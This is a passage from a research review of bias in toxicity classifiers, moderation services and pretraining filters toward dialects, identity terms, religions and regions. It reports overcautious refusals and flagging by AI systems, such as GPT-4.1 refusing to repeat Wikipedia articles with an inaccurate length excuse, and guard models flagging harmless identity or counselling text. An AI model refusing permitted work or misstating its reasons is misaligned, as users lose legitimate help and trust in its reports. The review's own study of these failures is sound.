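In 2018 Dixon and colleagues reported a fault in toxicity scoring at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic purely because they named an identity, as *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Some identity words appeared disproportionately often in abusive training comments, so the classifier learned to treat those words as signs of abuse. To measure this, Dixon and colleagues filled sentence templates with different identity words, producing 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. If two sentences differ only in the identity word, any difference in score must come from that word.

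Dialect is harder to isolate, because tweets in African American English don't come with matching versions in standard English. Sap and colleagues (2019) used existing tweets and, according to Sabadin and colleagues, found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate speech datasets, and that classifiers trained on those datasets reproduced the pattern. Tweets in African American English, and tweets by people who identified themselves as African American, were up to twice as likely as others to be labeled "offensive". Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five annotated Twitter datasets. For all five, the classifiers predicted abuse at substantially higher rates in African American English than in standard American English.

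The gaps in flag rates may partly reflect more abuse in one set of tweets, but an experiment by Sap and colleagues suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. When they told annotators a tweet's likely dialect, the annotators became significantly less likely to label it offensive. The tweets hadn't changed, so part of the gap must have come from how people read them. The experiment doesn't prove that the more lenient labels were right, since some annotators may have held back for fear of seeming prejudiced.

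In a more recent test, *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) scored 10,000 tweets in each dialect with toxic-bert, an open classifier trained on comments released by Jigsaw. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for standard English. But Ghimire didn't match the tweets by content, and used another model's predictions to label their dialect. Ghimire also assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless when calculating false positive rates, so any abusive tweet the classifier flagged counted as a mistake. The result is best read as another gap in flag rates.

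### The retirement of Perspective API

Many of the older studies used Perspective API, a free Jigsaw service that scores the toxicity of short texts from 0 to 1. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the last day of service is December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw is not offering direct help with moving to a replacement.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. They argue that many of the results were unreliable even while the service was running, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a widely used set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, cutting the number labelled toxic by 49%. A false positive rate measured in 2019 therefore describes the 2019 version, and from January nobody will be able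 to rerun the test on any version. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers have at least a fixed record.

Jigsaw also never documented who its annotators were or exactly what they labelled. Outsiders could show that Perspective flagged African American English too often, but they could not tell whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of text caused it.

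Jigsaw's Perspective API will still have influence after it closes, because Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released. Detoxify's documentation includes a warning about bias against vulnerable minorities. Newer guard models let whoever installs them supply a written definition of harm, which only changes who decides what counts as harmful.

### Identity words in commercial services

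*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested whether companies had fixed the problem that Dixon and colleagues described in 2018. In 2024, the team sent over five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and to Perspective.

In one experiment, they replaced a word for a minority group in each sentence with a word for the corresponding majority group and compared the two scores. They made 25,738 pairs of sentences from Dixon's templates and 9,190 from real posts. LGBTQ words raised the hate score on every service and in both sets of sentences. The average increase was 0.05 for LGBTQ words as a whole and 0.24 for "gay". Words for Black people and women raised scores only slightly. Words for Latinos usually scored lower than the corresponding words for white people. OpenAI's service appeared the least biased overall.

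Swap tests, which change only the group's name, can miss false positives triggered by other words. On ToxiGen, a dataset of largely machine-written statements about minorities, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jews. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. It also had very high false positive rates for content about Muslims, yet the swap test found no large penalty for words like "Muslim". Hartmann and colleagues suggest that words that tend to appear alongside them, such as "Islam", may be responsible.

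By contrast, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ToxiGen statements but missed 75% of the hateful ones, most of which contain no slurs or insults.

Two of the researchers also read 928 false positives and coded the likely cause of each. Depending on the service, 6% to 27% were neutral sentences in which a group's name seemed to have triggered the flag. Dialect accounted for only 1% to 7%. These are shares of all the false positives, so the low figure for dialect doesn't show that the services handle it well. If a dataset contains few posts in African American English, few of the false positives will involve it, however badly the service treats those posts.

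### Image filters and five English dialects

Measuring a filter's error rate on a dialect requires many texts in that dialect and matching texts in the standard language. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, August 2026) built such a set to test the filters that screen requests to image generators. The study started with 4,616 prompts in standard American English: 2,216 harmful ones from an existing benchmark and 2,400 harmless ones based on photo captions. GPT-5.4 then rewrote every prompt in African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English, producing 23,080 dialect prompts.

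They ran these through three text filters: NSFW-T, a small open classifier; LatentGuard, which measures how closely a prompt resembles a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts each filter flagged and the percentage of harmful prompts it caught.

| | NSFW-T: harmless flagged | NSFW-T: harmful caught | LatentGuard: harmless flagged | LatentGuard: harmful caught | OpenAI: harmless flagged | OpenAI: harmful caught |
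|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6 | 71.6 | 3.8 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 30.0 |
| African American | 32.4 | 88.1 | 8.1 | 52.4 | 0.1 | 26.9 |
| Chicano | 43.8 | 76.1 | 2.8 | 45.2 | 0.2 | 28.2 |
| Singaporean | 21.3 | 74.1 | 8.6 | 41.9 | 0.3 | 28.5 |
| Indian | 15.7 | 69.4 | 1.3 | 34.6 | 0.2 | 29.8 |
| Jamaican | 8.0 | 73.2 | 6.5 | 41.7 | 0.2 | 25.4 |

NSFW-T made by far the most mistakes on harmless prompts. It gave a prompt describing a modern passenger train at a station a score of 0.15 in standard English, below its cut-off of 0.5, but 0.93 in a Chicano English version that described the train's lights as "all glowing and stuff". However, it flagged fewer harmless prompts in Jamaican English than in standard English.

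OpenAI's service, by contrast, flagged almost no harmless prompts in any dialect, but it caught fewer harmful prompts in four of the five dialects, with the largest drop in Jamaican English. It also caught fewer harmful prompts in Bavarian than in standard German (24% versus 32%), and slightly fewer in Egyptian Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic.

LatentGuard flags harmful prompts more often when they are in dialect. Kim and colleagues call this "over-flagging", but a filter should catch harmful prompts in every dialect, so the higher figures mean that LatentGuard detected them better. Only flags on harmless prompts count as over-flagging, and the differences there are much smaller.

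### Could it just be unfamiliar spelling?

A sceptic might reply that these filters were trained on standard spelling and would make errors on any text that looks unusual, whether it came from a careless typist or someone writing in African American English.

Kim and colleagues tested this by randomly substituting, deleting and swapping letters in the standard prompts until each misspelled prompt was about as far from the original as the dialect version was. They measured distance with CLIP, a model that many image generators use to convert the meaning of a prompt into a list of numbers. They averaged the results over five sets of random typos. Some results are below, as percentage-point differences from standard English.

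| Filter and type of prompt | Dialect | Change with dialect | Change with typos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, harmless | Chicano | +28.2 | −0.1 | +28.3 |
| NSFW-T, harmless | African American | +16.8 | 0.0 | +16.8 |
| LatentGuard, harmless | African American | +4.3 | +3.1 | +1.2 |
| LatentGuard, harmless | Jamaican | +2.7 | +5.2 | −2.5 |
| OpenAI, harmful | African American | −3.1 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
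| OpenAI, harmful | Jamaican | −4.6 | −2.8 | −1.8 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that filters respond to features of dialect and not to unfamiliar text in general, but their results fully support this only for NSFW-T. Typos had almost no effect on how many harmless prompts NSFW-T flagged, while two of the dialects had a very large effect. Typos mattered more for the other two filters. They account for most of the extra harmless prompts that LatentGuard flagged in African American English, and they raised its false positive rate more than Jamaican English did. They also account for more than half of the drop in OpenAI's detection of harmful prompts in Jamaican English.

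Kim and colleagues also cite Indian English as evidence that filters link the features of marginalized dialects with toxicity, rather than penalizing unfamiliar grammar as such. With NSFW-T and OpenAI's service, the results for Indian English and matching typos differed by at most 1.6 points. But by their own description, Indian English keeps most of the grammar of standard English and differs mainly in vocabulary and pronunciation, so it isn't a good test of unfamiliar grammar. The harmful prompts also barely changed when rewritten in Indian English. Their average similarity to the originals was 0.97, where 1 means identical. The harmless prompts are more informative because they changed more. Their similarity was 0.75, about the same as for Singaporean English, yet NSFW-T flagged almost exactly as many as in standard English.

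At least one safeguard did affect Indian English. PromptGuard adds a learned safety instruction to the user's prompt inside the image generator. It noticeably degraded the match between prompt and picture for 40% of harmless prompts in Indian English, compared with 20% in standard English and 42% to 50% in the other dialects. The measure is crude, because a change of style or layout can also lower the match. A different safeguard, which steers the picture as it is generated, had this effect on fewer than 1% of harmless prompts in every dialect.

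### What artificial dialect cannot show

No speaker of the five dialects wrote or checked the prompts. Kim and colleagues did test whether GPT-5.4 had preserved the prompts' meaning when it rewrote them. They had a different model translate every prompt back into standard English, and an automated judge found that 98.5% of the translations had the same content as the originals. The rewriting is therefore unlikely to have turned harmless prompts into harmful ones. But this test doesn't show whether people who speak the dialects would phrase the requests this way, for example whether anyone in a Chicano community would write "all glowing and stuff" when asking for a picture of a train.

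The rewriting may also have changed more than dialect. The original harmless prompts were strings of keywords in the style of a photographer's notes, with lens settings and lighting, while many of the dialect versions read like casual speech. A filter could be reacting to the informality, which is also common in standard English. The typo test doesn't rule this out, because the misspelled prompts were still lists of keywords. The study lacks a comparison with a casual version of each prompt in standard English.

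The same difficulty affects *Dialect vs Demographics*, which tested chat models. Its African American English condition opens with "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", while its plain control only asks for a one-sentence response, so the dialect version also contains a greeting and an appeal for help. The researchers considered recruiting native speakers but worried that freely written prompts would vary in other ways and make some tasks harder than others. They say their results concern how models respond to cues of dialect, not to people's natural speech.

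Artificial text can also make a problem look too easy to solve. Kim and colleagues retrained a classifier like NSFW-T using only standard English, and its false positive rate in the dialects differed from its rate in standard English by an average of 11.5 points. When they replaced just 1% of the training prompts with dialect prompts, the gap shrank to about 0.1 points. This is good evidence that missing training data can cause the bias. But GPT-5.4 wrote all the dialect prompts used for training and testing, so the classifier may have learned to recognize only how GPT-5.4 writes Jamaican English, for example. Real speakers vary much more, so 1% might not be enough to close the gap for them.

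Natural text avoids these problems, but the two sets being compared may not be equally harmful, as was also true of the tweets in Ghimire's study. The best compromise may be to leave a real text unchanged and vary only what the reader knows about the writer, as Sap and colleagues did with their annotators.

### Slurs and who is speaking

Reclaimed slurs suit that approach especially well, because the same sentence can be affectionate from one person and abusive from another. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) made 109 templates from tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, and filled each with up to eight slurs. The slurs ranged from "queer", which many people now use neutrally, to words that remain insults in most settings. Six gender-queer annotators supplied the reference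 labels by judging each post twice, once as if a member of the group named by the slur had written it and once as if an outsider had.

The annotators labelled 15.5% of the posts harmful when the writer belonged to the group and 82.4% when the writer didn't. A filter given only the text labels a post the same way whoever wrote it, so it can't be right in both cases.

Dorn and colleagues tested Perspective, Detoxify and three older chat models (GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral). Among posts by queer people, GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the harmful ones, but only 18% of the posts it flagged were harmful, compared with about 16% if it had flagged every post. These figures imply that GPT-3.5 flagged roughly four in five of the harmless posts. Perspective and Detoxify also missed more than half of the harmful posts by outsiders, so they under-protected queer people as well as silencing them.

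Telling the chat models that a group member had written the post helped only a little. Adding four worked examples with explanations helped more. With these, LLaMA 2 caught 78% of the harmful posts by group members, but only 40% of the posts it flagged were harmful.

According to the study, the models did worst on posts whose wording made it clear that the writer belonged to the group, such as posts that say "us" about the people the slur names. This claim is based on F1 scores, which never rose above 0.24 on these posts. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are harmful with the share of harmful posts that the model flags, and it tends to fall when harmful posts are rare, even if the model treats harmless posts no worse. The published figures imply that only about 15 of these 464 posts were harmful, and that GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged roughly 60% of the harmless ones, compared with about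 80% of harmless posts by group members overall. The rates for LLaMA 2 and Mistral were also lower on these posts. The chat models therefore probably made some use of the clues about the writer, though not nearly enough.

Dorn and colleagues also selected tweets that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic. This was a sensible way to find difficult cases, but the error rates don't apply to queer people's posts in general. The rates are likely to be highest for Detoxify and models with similar training.

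### HateCheck and its contrasting cases

HateCheck (Röttger et al., 2021) tests for the same problem more broadly, using short English sentences grouped by purpose: attacking someone with a slur, using a slur with pride, quoting hate speech to condemn it, denying a hateful claim, or swearing without attacking anyone. Hateful and harmless cases often share a word. For example, "We fought hard for queer rights" is harmless and "That's only natural for a queer like you" is hateful, so a system that reacts only to the word "queer" will get one of them wrong.

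Röttger and colleagues tested two research models and two commercial services. Sabadin and colleagues report that the four systems passed only about 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, and that the commercial services did worst. The systems made almost no errors on harmless swearing, such as praise that includes a swear word. The likely reason is that harmless swearing is common in the data used to train such systems, while affectionate uses of slurs by the communities that have reclaimed them are much rarer.

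A later version of HateCheck covers ten more languages, with cases that native speakers wrote or checked. In 2026, Sabadin and colleagues used both versions to test five open systems in eleven languages. The systems were the keyword list and smaller Qwen3Guard mentioned earlier, a multilingual toxicity classifier, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, a guard model trained for safety moderation in 17 languages, including all eleven in the test.

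For each language, they measured how often a system flagged harmless statements that resemble hate and how often it missed implicit hate, meaning hateful statements without slurs, swearing or open insults. The results for three of the languages, in percent, show how much the systems' errors differ. The Hindi cases are in Latin script, which people often use to write Hindi online.

| | English: harmless flagged | English: hate missed | Arabic: harmless flagged | Arabic: hate missed | Romanised Hindi: harmless flagged | Romanised Hindi: hate missed |
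|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 53 | 61 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Toxicity classifier | 52 | 42 | 44 | 52 | 58 | 19 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41 | 15 | 43 | 50 | 23 | 72 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26 | 9 | 29 | 63 | 20 | 77 |
| PolyGuard | 61 | 1 | 69 | 16 | 57 | 40 |

The results on harmless sentences are misleadingly good in romanised Hindi, as they were for the keyword list in Arabic. Four of the five systems flagged fewer harmless cases in romanised Hindi than in any other language, but the same four missed at least 40% of the hate. The keyword list could not match any of the test sentences because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the usual script for the language.

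### Comparing the systems with native speakers

Sabadin and colleagues also calculated each system's AUC for separating implicit hate from the harmless look-alikes. They compared this with the accuracy of individual native speakers who had labelled the same cases, averaging each speaker's accuracy on hateful cases and on harmless ones. The comparison favours the systems, because a system that ranks the cases well gets a high AUC even if its cut-off is bad.

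In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system scored reliably below the native speakers, by 6 to 55 points. Three of the four exceptions were in French. The French-language annotators had labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless cases as hateful, so they set a low standard for comparison, and it's unclear whether the systems or the reference labels explain these results. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch, which was only narrowly an exception.

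Larger models did better in most languages. Across the nine languages other than Arabic and romanised Hindi, the average AUC was 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard and 0.81 for both the large one and PolyGuard. In Arabic, it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54, barely better than guessing. The larger models therefore widened the gap between these two and the other languages. Native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in romanised Hindi, so the difficulty of the cases doesn't explain the models' low scores. Both languages have many speakers and plenty of online text. Results might be worse for languages with much less data, but this test didn't include any.

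The exact figures are less reliable for several reasons. Sabadin and colleagues used the three guard models to detect hate speech, but the models are meant to judge requests to chat models. The harmless and hateful cases came from different parts of HateCheck and were not matched one to one. Each language had only about 20 templates for implicit hate. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so some systems may have seen it in training, which would inflate their scores.

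Sabadin and colleagues' permutation test of two guard models, PolyGuard and the larger Qwen3Guard, gives good evidence that some languages get less protection from hate, but little evidence that any language is over-flagged more than the rest. For both models, the differences in missed hate between languages were far too large to be chance, even without Hindi. The differences in false positive rates were no greater than chance would produce. PolyGuard's rates ranged over 12.3 points across the eleven languages, and chance alone would produce a range of about 12.6. The paper highlights PolyGuard's results in Arabic as a case where one language fares worst on both kinds of error, but the test supports only part of this. PolyGuard missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except romanised Hindi. It also flagged 69% of harmless Arabic cases, its highest rate in any language, but that ranking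 could be due to chance.

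## Audits of existing text: what filters remove from web pages, scripts and posts

Auditors can run filters over text that people wrote for their own reasons, sort it by subject or by the author's dialect, and compare how much of each group's text the filters remove. For example, an auditor could collect web pages about slaughtering an animal for Eid and pages about field-dressing a deer, then compare the share of each that a pretraining filter removes. Template sentences and machine-written dialect allow cleaner comparisons, but hardly anyone writes that way.

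The count would show what a filter does to real pages, including long, messy ones that no researcher would think to write. But the two sets of pages differ in more than religion. If the Eid pages include more news reports about animal cruelty, for example, that could explain why more of them are removed. An auditor can reduce the problem by having people judge which of the removed pages were harmless. Few audits so far have done this well.

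### The C4 word list

The best-known case is C4, a collection of English web pages that Google researchers built to train a language model called T5. The researchers dropped every page containing any word on a blocklist originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes slurs, but also the word "sex". In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. They sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by topic. The largely sexual clusters held only 31% of the pages, and other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics.

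They also used a classifier trained on tweets to guess each page's dialect. The list had removed 42% of the pages classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English.

These are flag rates, so they don't show how many of the removed pages were harmless. Dodge and colleagues read a small sample of removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. The list therefore discarded a good deal of harmless writing about gay people, but most of the sampled pages were the kind it was meant to catch.

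*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) cites research on "mock impoliteness", the playful rudeness that LGBTQ people use among themselves to cope with hostility. Insults used this way may be harmless, but a toxicity score that doesn't account for their purpose will count them as abuse.

### Does the dialect classifier find dialect?

The 42% figure depends on the classifier, and later work gives reason to doubt it. In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English read 1,054 texts, most of which the same classifier had picked out of C4 as probably being in that dialect. Fewer than half had identifiable features of the dialect. The share was lowest, at 23%, among texts to which the classifier gave a probability above 0.9, compared with 45% among those between 0.5 and 0.6. Many of the texts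 without them were lists of search terms and names of musicians such as Lil Wayne.

The list removes an unusually large share of the pages the classifier picks out. Deas and colleagues counted 447,032 such pages before filtering and 280,604 after, a loss of 37%, while C4 as a whole lost about 8%. They also ran a separate detector for grammatical features of African American English, such as leaving out "is" in "he running". Every feature it looked for was rarer after filtering. This is better evidence that the list removes dialect, although they ran the detector only on pages the first classifier had selected.

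They then tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on another web collection. Thirteen were more likely to keep White-aligned English than African American English. But the texts in this test all had a classifier probability of at least 0.8, and native speakers had found African American English in fewer than a third of the C4 texts in that range. Some of the filters may therefore have been rejecting misclassified text, such as lists of rappers' names, rather than the dialect.

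When Deas and colleagues tested text of known origin, 11 of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of ordinary conversation than song lyrics or tweets. Few such transcripts exist online, so the researchers suspect that the choice of sources affects the presence of African American English in training data more than filtering does. Their counts support this, since the classifier assigned only 0.11% of C4's pages to the dialect even without the word list.

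Speakers of the dialect would not necessarily want more of these pages kept. The three native speakers judged that 29% of the dialect texts left in C4 were inappropriate for a model to generate and that 25% reinforced stereotypes. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. Both rates were higher when the word list was not applied. However, the three speakers agreed very little about which texts were inappropriate, and no more than chance about which reinforced stereotypes.

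### Seven systems on the same sentences

The broadest recent audit, a June 2026 study by Stranisci and colleagues, tested the three guard models described earlier and four pretraining filters. The filters were the C4 word list; Hatebase, a list of racist and misogynist slurs; the toxicity classifier used to build the Dolma training dataset; and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The study took English sentences from an August 2024 web crawl and used Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia, to identify mentions of gender and world regions. The table shows the percentage of sentences that five of these systems each flagged.

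| People or region mentioned | C4 word list | Dolma classifier | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Men | 47.3 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Western Europe | 46.4 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |
| East Asia | 82.2 | 31.0 | 51.8 | 59.9 | 82.7 |
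| Central America | 99.3 | 8.1 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |

Hatebase flagged at most 16% of the sentences about any group, and HateBERT less than 1%. Qwen3Guard's figures are high partly because they include its "controversial" verdicts.

Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the rates don't mean that the word list would remove three-quarters of everything written about transgender people. When they ran the guards on 257,210 unflagged sentences from the same web pages, each guard classified only 1.5% to 4.2% as unsafe.

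The published rates don't quite fit this description of the sample either. If each sentence had triggered at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for each group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender people they add up to 77%, so some sentences must have entered the comparison in another way.

An earlier test on the same web crawl avoids the problem by including sentences that no filter had flagged. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters over all the sentences they found that named a person with a Wikidata entry. The C4 word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonized countries and minorities in the West, the rates were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. The true removal rates are therefore far lower than those in the table, at least for people well known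 enough to have an entry. But the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is higher, at about 1.8 instead of 1.3. Neither study gives a rate for all mentions of transgender people, so the size of the gap for them in ordinary web text is unknown.

### Sexual vocabulary and the Central American figure

Only some of the systems flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones. The C4 word list, which consists mostly of sexual terms, flagged them 1.6 times as often, and the three guards flagged them 1.5 to 1.8 times as often. Hatebase and the Dolma classifier, which target slurs and toxicity, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. All three guards' flags also matched the word list's more closely than any other filter's.

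The simplest explanation is that more of the transgender sentences contained sexual words. Some may have come from pornographic sites, which often label performers as transgender and which a filter for sexual content is supposed to catch. Others may have mentioned the sex someone was assigned at birth, which a list that includes "sex" would also catch. Removing sentences of this second kind would clearly be suppression. Stranisci and colleagues do not break down their annotators' judgements by group, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gap each kind accounts for.

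The Central American result is almost certainly due more to the sentences than to the filters. More than 99% of the sentences contained a word from a sexual vocabulary list, but the Dolma classifier flagged only 8%, the lowest share for any region. That pattern would come from pornography or escort advertising rather than ordinary writing about Guatemala or Panama. This explanation is more plausible because the study uses United Nations regions, which place Mexico in Central America, and "Mexican" is a common label on pornographic sites.

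Hatebase flagged 0.2% of the Central American sentences, a rate that requires at least 400 sentences, so chance in a tiny sample isn't a good explanation. But the sentences could still come from a few websites that repeat the same text. Stranisci and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for these rates as if every sentence were independent, which would make such a sample look much more informative than it is. They don't quote any of the Central American sentences or say how many sites they came from.

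They suggest that flagging these sentences could lead models to neglect the region. If they are mostly pornographic, however, removing them might improve what a model learns about Central Americans. Reading a hundred of the sentences would probably settle the question.

### What the annotators would have kept

The study's main evidence that the systems make mistakes is that annotators would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that guards flagged and 88.5% of those that filters flagged. However, there were only two annotators, and the sample over-represented sentences on which the systems disagreed. The sampling probably raised both figures, because it left out many sentences that every system flagged, and those are likely to include the most obvious pornography.

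The annotators and the guards also had different tasks. Stranisci and colleagues asked annotators whether they would remove a text and what harm might follow from keeping or removing it, while guards classify whether a message in a conversation is safe. A person could reasonably keep an escort advertisement in a training set and still not want a chatbot to write one.

Some of the annotators' judgements are hard to reconcile. They marked 41 sentences for removal because they treated sex workers as sexual commodities, and 22 to keep because removal would make sex workers less visible, but advertisements for sexual services appear in both groups. They would also have kept a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreign voters, on the grounds that it expressed a political viewpoint, though others might call it hateful. The Dolma classifier made a less debatable mistake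 when it flagged a description of how to examine a wart.

Even if all their judgements were right, 91.3% would be the share of flags that were wrong, not the false positive rate, which is the share of all harmless sentences that the guards flagged. A guard that flags very little could be wrong in nine out of ten of its flags and still let almost all harmless text through.

### Film plots and online comments

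Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, came closer to measuring false positive rates, because each text was labelled as acceptable or not. They sent about 568,000 texts to five moderation systems: Perspective, Google's and OpenAI's services, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. Most were comments, tweets and other short texts with existing labels for toxicity or hate. The rest were mainly summaries of films and television episodes, for which age ratings served as the labels. Any flag on the summary of a film rated PG-13 or milder counted as a mistake.

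All five systems often flagged harmless texts about religions other than Christianity. The odds of a wrong flag were 3.1 times as high for these texts on OpenAI's service, 3.8 times on Claude and 5.4 times on Llama Guard, in a regression that controlled for the other groups mentioned, text length and dataset type.

The filters often penalized texts about majority groups too. Llama Guard penalized texts about white people more than texts about non-white people. Claude wrongly flagged 25% of the longer texts about men, compared with 8% of longer texts overall. Most wrong flags on these texts were for violence, so films about men may contain more fighting. The same could be true of films about religious minorities if many deal with war or persecution.

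To separate the effect of identity words from that of the surrounding text, Proebsting and colleagues also tested filters on the template sentences that Dixon and colleagues created in 2018. Words for non-Christian religions produced fewer wrong flags than average on OpenAI's service, Llama Guard and Claude. Google's service gave these words high scores, but it scored words for Christians just as high. LGBTQ words produced 3.6 times the average rate of wrong flags on OpenAI's service. OpenAI had trained its service on similar templates, which may have improved its results on this test. Still, the results match what Hartmann and colleagues found when they swapped identity words. Words such as "gay" can trigger flags by themselves, while the problem with texts about Islam and other minority religions seems to come mostly from the text around the religion's name.

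Proebsting and colleagues read 50 flags from each system on the comments and tweets that the original labels counted as wrong. They judged that 23 of OpenAI's and 18 of Llama Guard's involved text biased against a named group. In some of these cases, the system may have been right and the original label wrong. For example, if annotators had missed the hostility in an anti-Muslim comment, it would count as harmless text about a non-Christian religion, and flagging it would look like suppressing speech about Muslims rather than protecting them.

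### Encyclopedia articles and therapy sessions

Wikipedia articles are useful for testing filters because they are rarely abusive, whatever their subject. In summer 2025, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, began asking chat models every two weeks to repeat 3,121 articles on social issues word for word. They also ran the articles through OpenAI's moderation service. GPT-5 refused to repeat 1.2% of the articles and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%, though the models have since been superseded. The moderation service flagged 2.4%.

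Violence accounted for 81.5% of the moderation service's flags, including one on an article about human rights abuses in Turkmenistan. A filter that doesn't distinguish descriptions of violence from threats will tend to flag the history of any persecuted people. This may be why religious traditions were among the three most-flagged categories when Dai and colleagues imitated ChatGPT by combining OpenAI's models with its moderation service. The leading topics in that category were Islam, Muslim Americans and Judaism.

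The reasons models gave for refusing were unreliable. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in China, giving its length as one reason, yet it repeated longer articles more than 380 times. It cited length in 70% of its refusals. The Uyghur article was among those on subjects that China censors, and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, refused 31% of the articles in that category. Government rules are a more likely cause of DeepSeek's refusals than caution about minorities.

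Dai and colleagues also report sudden changes, such as a rise in GPT-5's refusals of abortion articles from none to 20% in early September 2025. Only two articles produced that rise, and each round included just one attempt per article. GPT-4.1 had not refused the article on anti-abortion movements in the regular rounds, but it refused in 75 of 100 further attempts. Small changes between rounds could therefore be due to chance. A refusal to recite an article also doesn't show that the model would refuse a question about its subject.

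A moderation system's categories can affect what it flags as much as its errors do. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, ran three systems on 258 transcripts of counselling sessions. OpenAI's service flagged 2%, Google's ShieldGemma 1% and Llama Guard 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags fell under "Specialized Advice", a category that treats medical, legal or financial advice as unsafe. Counsellors often give advice, so the category covers much of their ordinary work.

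The study didn't compare cultural groups, but the same category could plausibly catch a grandmother's instructions for a herbal remedy. It would also catch many conversations about pharmacy medicines, so it wouldn't necessarily treat traditional medicine worse. The extra flags also added little protection. Llama Guard flagged 34% of the harmful responses by therapists, and its balanced accuracy of 0.51 (0.5 is guessing) implies that it flagged almost as large a share of the acceptable ones.

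### What a model loses when filters remove text

Pretraining filters affect users only if they change the model trained on the remaining text. Dodge and colleagues write that filtering will directly cause models to perform poorly on text from and about minorities, but they didn't train a model to check. A proper test would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the removed pages and one without, and asking both about the practices those pages described, which none of the audits above did.

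Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, provide the closest evidence. They found that methods for making a language model's output less toxic also made it produce worse text in response to prompts that were in African American English or mentioned minorities. They attribute this to misleading correlations in toxicity datasets, like those described earlier. But making a model's output less toxic is different from removing pages before training, and language models have improved greatly since 2021.

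Other evidence is less direct. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite Longpre and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained without toxic pages were worse at recognizing toxicity. If that holds for current models, a filter meant to protect minorities could make a model worse at spotting abuse against them. Stranisci and colleagues cite Rathi and Radford (2026) as showing that filtering out medical text weakens a model's medical ability. Removing pages about folk medicine may similarly weaken a model's knowledge of it, and the loss could be greater because there are fewer such pages.

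Outsiders can rarely check what companies remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about filtering over time. They found no mention of a filter for harmful text in the pretraining data in the reports for Claude, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and others. The audits therefore test filters that developers have published, which may behave differently from those used for the leading models.

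Quality filters may also change the training data more than harm filters do. One that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested, modelled on pages that Reddit users had linked to, removed 45% of mentions of Western men and 33% of mentions of Western women. None of their harm filters removed more than 4.2% of any group's mentions. From their figures, the C4 word list lowers women's share of all mentions only from 21.5% to 21.2%, while this quality filter raises it to 24.7%. The *SLAyiNG* study's results for queer slang, described earlier, suggest the same. An audit of harm filters alone could therefore miss most of the change in a group's representation before training begins.

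## Prompt experiments: which requests chat models refuse, and about whom

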